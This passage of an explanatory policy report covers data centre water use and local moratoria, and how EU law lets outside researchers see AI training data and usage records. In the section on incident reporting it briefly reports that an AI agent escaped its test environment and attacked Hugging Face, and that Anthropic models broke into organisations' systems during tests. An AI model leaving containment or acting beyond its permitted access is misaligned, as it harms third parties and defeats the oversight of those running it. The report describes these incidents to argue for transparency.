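The European Union requires operators of all but small data centres to report their energy and water use to a European database, but it publishes only combined totals. IHRB's *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from a human rights research institute, says that technology companies successfully lobbied for the provisions that keep individual sites' figures confidential. Companies can argue that detailed figures would reveal how much computing they run, but a national total is of little use to residents who want to know how much water one data centre takes from their reservoir. California's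 filings, by contrast, will be public but scattered among hundreds of local offices.

### Local votes and moratoria

Information gives residents little influence unless somebody can act on it. IHRB argues that companies often consult communities without sharing any power, so people take part in hearings but don't change the outcome. Local votes and moratoria (temporary bans on new approvals) give communities that power directly.

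By CNBC's count, 41 local measures to restrict data centres were on ballots in 10 states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents cited utility bills and air pollution as well as water, so the results don't show how many people would accept a data centre that used no water.

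Some places had acted earlier. Voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, approved a permanent ban in June, and Coachella's city council later passed one too. Denver paused permits for new data centres for a year from May, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, and New York State enacted a one-year moratorium. The Water Foundation reports that dozens of cities and counties had passed moratoria by early 2026. A moratorium gives officials time to study the effects and write rules, but developers can challenge it in court. National Law Review explains that a local government needs authority under state law to impose one, and that a later state law on water may override it.

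A case in Uruguay shows how much access to information can matter. In 2023, during the country's worst drought in decades, Google was planning a data centre near Montevideo, where tap water had turned salty. Daniel Pena, a researcher at the University of the Republic, had to take legal action to get the environment ministry's figures on the site's water use. The figures, which The Guardian reported that July, showed that the data centre would use 7.6 million litres (2 million gallons) of drinking water a day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. After protests, Google went ahead with the project but changed the design to air cooling, which protected the water supply.

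### Do refusals reduce computing or move it?

A developer whose project is refused can abandon it, redesign it or build elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how often each happens. According to the Water Foundation, local campaigns stopped 20 American projects, worth more than $41 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Nearly 3,000 data centres were in development at the time. A cancelled project may also reappear in another county under a new name.

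Most of the computing capacity that local votes block is probably built elsewhere. The chips already exist or are on order, and companies lose money while chips they have paid for sit in a warehouse. Suppose local refusals stop a tenth of planned capacity and four-fifths of that moves to places that had not refused. Total planned capacity then falls by only 2%, while the places that accept data centres get about 9% more than they otherwise would. The loss would be larger if suitable sites with power became scarce, which is more likely if whole states refuse. Members of Congress have proposed a federal moratorium on some new data centres, but companies could respond by building abroad.

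Data centre projects may go to places with less power to refuse them. A small county with few staff and little tax revenue may accept terms that a rich suburb would reject. According to the Water Foundation, two-thirds of new American data centre construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, and data centres are more likely to be near communities of colour. Next 10's *Data Centers Expanding into Water-Stressed, Vulnerable Communities Across California* describes a similar pattern there.

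These patterns could also arise because land and electricity are cheap in such places. Poorer communities also sometimes refuse data centres. The council of Coachella, a desert city where many farmworkers live, banned them to public applause. If a state set the same minimum terms everywhere, as California has done for infrastructure costs, developers would gain less by looking for the weakest negotiator. Regional rules would also protect people downstream, who share the water but have no vote in the town that approves the data centre.

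### How far water bears on safety

Water matters much more for fairness and public consent than for the safety of AI systems. None of the American laws and bills described here takes account of what a data centre computes. Even a strict limit on water would do little to limit computing, because a company can switch to dry cooling. In the earlier Nevada comparison, dry cooling was associated with only 6 to 10% more electricity per unit of computing.

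Safety researchers' clusters need very little water. At the 1 litre per kWh used in the earlier example, cooling a hundred H100s would evaporate about 340,000 gallons a year, roughly what seven American homes use indoors. Water filings might help a government find large undeclared clusters, but they would be little help in finding dry-cooled sites, which use little water. Another California law of September 2026 requires monthly energy reports, which would be a better guide.

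Moratoria could slow AI development if enough places adopted them at once, and some voters may want that. But, like a power shortage, they would also delay safety research and favour the richest companies.

Communities willing to host a data centre could bargain for some of its computing power. IHRB recommends community benefit agreements, enforceable contracts that usually cover matters such as jobs, infrastructure and pollution. A town could add computing time for researchers at a nearby university. One per cent of a 100 MW site filled with H100s would supply about 6 million GPU-hours a year, three-quarters of what Britain's AIRR offered in its largest open call. Residents might reasonably prefer lower water bills, and a town with few other prospects may not be able to insist on either.

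## What data outside researchers may see under European Union law

Even with all the chips, power and water it needs, a university can't find out what data a company trained its model on, or what people use the model for, unless the company or the law allows it. Two European Union laws are meant to help, though neither has yet given safety researchers much information. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest online services.

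### What outsiders can't establish on their own

Training data would help researchers trace the source of a model's dangerous knowledge or bias, and would show whether the model was trained on the questions used to test it. Suppose a developer reports that its model gives safe answers to 95% of the questions in a published safety test. If the questions and reference answers were in the training data, the model may have memorised them, and the score is poor evidence of how it responds to real users. A researcher can reword the questions and see whether the score falls, but the new wording may simply be harder, so the researcher would need the training data to be sure.

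Records of use show what people do with a finished model. A researcher can write a thousand questions about suicide and count the bad answers, but this test doesn't show how many people in distress ask such questions, or how the model replies to them after hours of conversation.

Developers must report incidents to the EU at once, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, but researchers have no right to read those reports. In July 2026 an AI agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Later that month Anthropic revealed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Nobody outside the companies can tell from such announcements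 how many incidents stay secret or whether incidents are becoming more common.

### What developers must disclose about training data

The AI Act requires every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, even a free and open-source one, to publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Commission wants the summaries to help copyright holders, people whose personal data developers may have used, and researchers who study a model's risks and limitations.

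The table compares the form with a real summary, OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Type of data | What the developer must disclose | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| All text | One of three size ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | The name of each, with a link | Common Crawl, without a link or version |
| Websites the developer copied itself | The names of the top 10% of sites, by amount of content | Categories such as patent repositories and government resources, but no names |
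| Licensed data | Whether it has licences, and for which media | Neither "yes" nor "no", with a note about partnerships |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which products | "No" for conversations with the model, but "yes" for other products, including ChatGPT |
| Data made by AI | The models that made it | Three earlier GPT models, and unnamed specialised ones |

Common Crawl is a regularly updated public archive of web pages, so a reader can't look up which pages OpenAI used without knowing the version. The answers on user data are also confusing, because people who use ChatGPT are talking to OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have meant that nobody had yet talked to GPT-6 Astra itself.

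Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. The Commission left these out to protect trade secrets, and because the law requires only a summary. Developers must name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is:

10 trillion × 0.03 = 300 billion tokens

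That is as much text as the Pythia models' entire training data, and a developer would not have to name any smaller dataset. A leaked safety test would be far smaller. A thousand questions of 100 tokens each come to 100,000 tokens, or one part in a hundred million. So even a perfectly completed form would not show whether a model had been trained on the test. A list of websites would be more useful, because a researcher could check it for sites that host the test or a collection of weapons manuals.

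### How well developers have complied

Developers have had to publish summaries for new models since 2 August 2025 and have until August 2027 to publish them for older models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could not enforce this duty until 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), but enforcement against developers of general-purpose models began on time. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

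Few developers complied before they could be fined. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found only five documents to assess for *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), including one from Microsoft that the company had not labelled as a summary under the Act. They found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. By 7 August the AI Accountability Lab, the group at Trinity College Dublin where two of the three work, had found 39. By early December its running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80, with another 46 models that the lab thinks need a summary but don't appear to have one. Developers released many new models in those months, which explains some of the rise, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines also contributed.

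The public summaries have improved less in quality than in number. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) typically gave them a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. Most developers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used, and none listed the websites they had copied. GPT-6 Astra's summary later got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to small or publicly backed developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative.

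These grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much a reader learns about the data. Bria, which says it trains only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness partly because the form requires so little about such data. Blankvoort and colleagues score up to 242 details and give more weight to those they consider important. They also count optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a low grade doesn't prove that a developer broke the law. The missing website names are a clearer failing, because the form explicitly requires them.

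Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said about 20 had to answer questions on copyright and training data and about 10 on safety (TVN24). The questions on training data went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office (Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). A company that had published a vague summary may therefore have escaped this first round.

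### How a researcher requests internal data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right that the AI Act doesn't, which is to ask for data that a company keeps to itself. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has formally designated them as "very large". An application goes through these steps:

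1. The researcher applies through an EU website, either to the regulator in their own country or to the one in the country where the company has its EU base.
2. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who pays for the work, and be able to keep the data secure. The request must cover only data the project needs, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
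3. The regulator in the company's country makes the final decision. For the many technology companies based in Ireland, this is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
4. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The company has 15 days to ask for changes, and may do so only because it doesn't have the data or because access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative.
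5. The regulator rules on the company's objection. It can also end a researcher's access later if the researcher no longer meets the conditions.

A regulator can refuse anyone who fails a condition in the second step. It must also refuse research that doesn't help people understand "systemic risks" in the EU, which include illegal content, threats to elections, and harm to children or to users' mental health. These risks cover a good deal of safety research, but a group studying whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili would have to show that its work concerns risks in the EU.

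Applications opened on 29 October 2025, after the Commission adopted detailed rules in a delegated act that July. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that researchers had filed almost 50 requests by May 2026 and none had received any data. An official told her that the process was improving. Seven months is still a long wait compared with the American NAIRR, which decides on computing time in about six weeks, though granting computing time carries less risk than sharing private records.

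Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles much of the work. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it encourages researchers elsewhere in the EU to apply through their own country's regulator first, because it expects so many applications. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator must consider, among other things, whether the research in each application really concerns systemic risks and complies with data protection and copyright law.

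### The decision against X

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also gives researchers a simpler right to data that is already public on a platform, such as posts and view counts. They apply directly to the company and don't need a regulator's approval. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. One of the three reasons was that X had made this data too hard for researchers to get.

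*X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) cites a record that researchers keep of their dealings with platforms. None of the applications to X in that record led to direct access. X either rejected researchers outright or repeatedly sent them further questions.

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix researchers' access to its data. X promised to screen applications faster, give eligible researchers free access through its programming interface (API), and state in its terms that they may collect public data automatically. The national regulators' joint board had found the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. X has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an outside audit.

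The case shows that the Commission will punish a company for shutting researchers out, which a voluntary programme can't do. But it took years of complaints and concerned data that anyone can see on the site. Companies have much stronger reasons to resist handing over private records.

### Does the law cover chatbots?

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot to come under these rules. OpenAI had reported about 159 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so researchers can't yet use Article 40 to get its data.

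It is unsettled how much ChatGPT data outside researchers will be able to request under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can search the web. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports that it was given this label because the law has no category for very large AI services. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the law's duties, including data access, as applying to the search function, which only some ChatGPT users use. If regulators read the law narrowly, a researcher could study how ChatGPT answers questions about an election by searching the web, but not how it responds to a lonely teenager in a conversation with no search.

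A chatbot can also come under the law as part of a platform the Commission has already designated. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images people had made with its chatbot, Grok. A standalone chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU remains outside Article 40, however dangerous its model is.

### Access at a company's discretion

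Until these laws take full effect, most of what outsiders know about how people use chatbots comes from the companies. Anthropic publishes regular statistics on what people use its Claude models for. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 1.2 million people a week.

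No outside researcher could have produced that figure, and it's valuable to anyone who works on suicide prevention. But OpenAI chose what to count and wrote the software that did the counting. An outsider can't check how many cases the software missed or read the replies those people received. Programmes that give researchers free credits to query a model don't help, since they don't show anyone else's conversations.

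A company can also stop sharing data whenever it likes. Twitter ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that many researchers used to follow posts on Meta's platforms (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Boutopoulou warns that researchers are losing data just as governments introduce new protections for children online that need evaluating.

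Voluntary releases are quicker than the legal route, and they can cover every user in the world and every kind of conversation. The legal route is narrower, but the researcher chooses the question, and the company can't cancel the project because it dislikes the answer. Safety research needs both, at least until regulators have approved enough requests to show how far the legal right extends.

### Reasons to keep data closed, and secure rooms

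Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing records of use. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and few expected university researchers to read what they wrote. Removing names may not be enough to protect them, because the details of a conversation can identify the person.

Copyright gives reasons both to disclose training data and to withhold it. Authors and publishers want developers to disclose what they copied, but a developer that licensed a newspaper's archive may have no right to share it with researchers. Detailed lists would also help people who want to sue. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that it had copied users' comments, and the AI Accountability Lab found that Anthropic's summaries gave no information about which sites it had copied.

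Developers say that their choice of data is a trade secret. This claim has some merit, since a competitor could save a lot of money by copying a good mix. But it is weaker for a list of well-known websites, and it doesn't justify withholding data from a regulator or an approved researcher who must keep it confidential. Sharing data can also create security risks. For example, a collection of conversations in which users bypassed a model's safeguards would be very useful for repairing those safeguards, but just as useful to an attacker.

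A secure research environment can address many of these concerns. The data stays on protected computers, which a researcher uses in a locked room or through a controlled connection. The researcher can analyze the records but can't copy them, and staff check the results for personal or confidential details before releasing them. *Verified Researchers and Data Access*, from the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that the Commission's 2025 rules allow companies to provide data in this way or through an API.

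Such rooms have drawbacks. Checking results takes time, and other researchers can't easily repeat the work unless they also get access. If the company runs the room, it may be able to see what a researcher is looking for and prepare its defence. A room run by a university or a public body would avoid this problem, but the company would have to trust another organisation with its data.

### What data is worth without chips

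Data can be copied without being used up, so researchers don't have to wait in line for it as they do for chips or power. The decision is who may see the data and under what conditions. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because leaked private conversations can't be recalled the way a supercomputer centre can take back a careless team's unused GPU-hours.

The computing needed to analyse the data is still scarce, and some projects need much more of it than others. The table gives rough figures for a researcher who obtains 10 trillion tokens of training text or a sample of conversations. The figures are based on H100s running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed when sorting text, and a price of $2 per GPU-hour. The training figures use timings from Khandelwal and colleagues.

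| Task | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search the training text for exact copies of test questions | None, since ordinary processors can do it | – |
| Sort a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each, using a model with 8 billion parameters | 6 | $11 |
| Sort all the training text by subject, using the same model | 56,000 | $112,000 |
| Train a 6.9-billion-parameter model twice, with and without suspect material, on 300 billion tokens | 12,300 | $25,000 |
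| The same comparison on all 10 trillion tokens | 410,000 | $820,000 |

A small group could therefore do a lot with records of use, or search the training text for a leaked test, without a large computing grant. At about four bytes per token, the whole text would take up some 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. The group would need far more computing power to find out how the data affects a model, for example whether removing certain chemistry papers makes it less able to help build a weapon. With eight H100s, the last comparison in the table would take almost six years.

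*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) argues that universities can't compete with companies at building the most advanced systems and should instead concentrate on judging the quality and origins of knowledge. This work would need less computing power than building models, but universities can't trace where a model's knowledge came from if the developer discloses only "Common Crawl" as a data source.

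Secure rooms make the shortage of computing power worse, because researchers can't take the data to their own university's cluster. They have to use the machines in the room, which can serve only so many people at once, so researchers have to queue even though the data itself could easily be copied. A regulator that approves a large project should check that the room has enough chips for it. A public programme such as Britain's AIRR could supply them by setting up a secure environment on its supercomputer and granting access to the data and the GPU-hours together.
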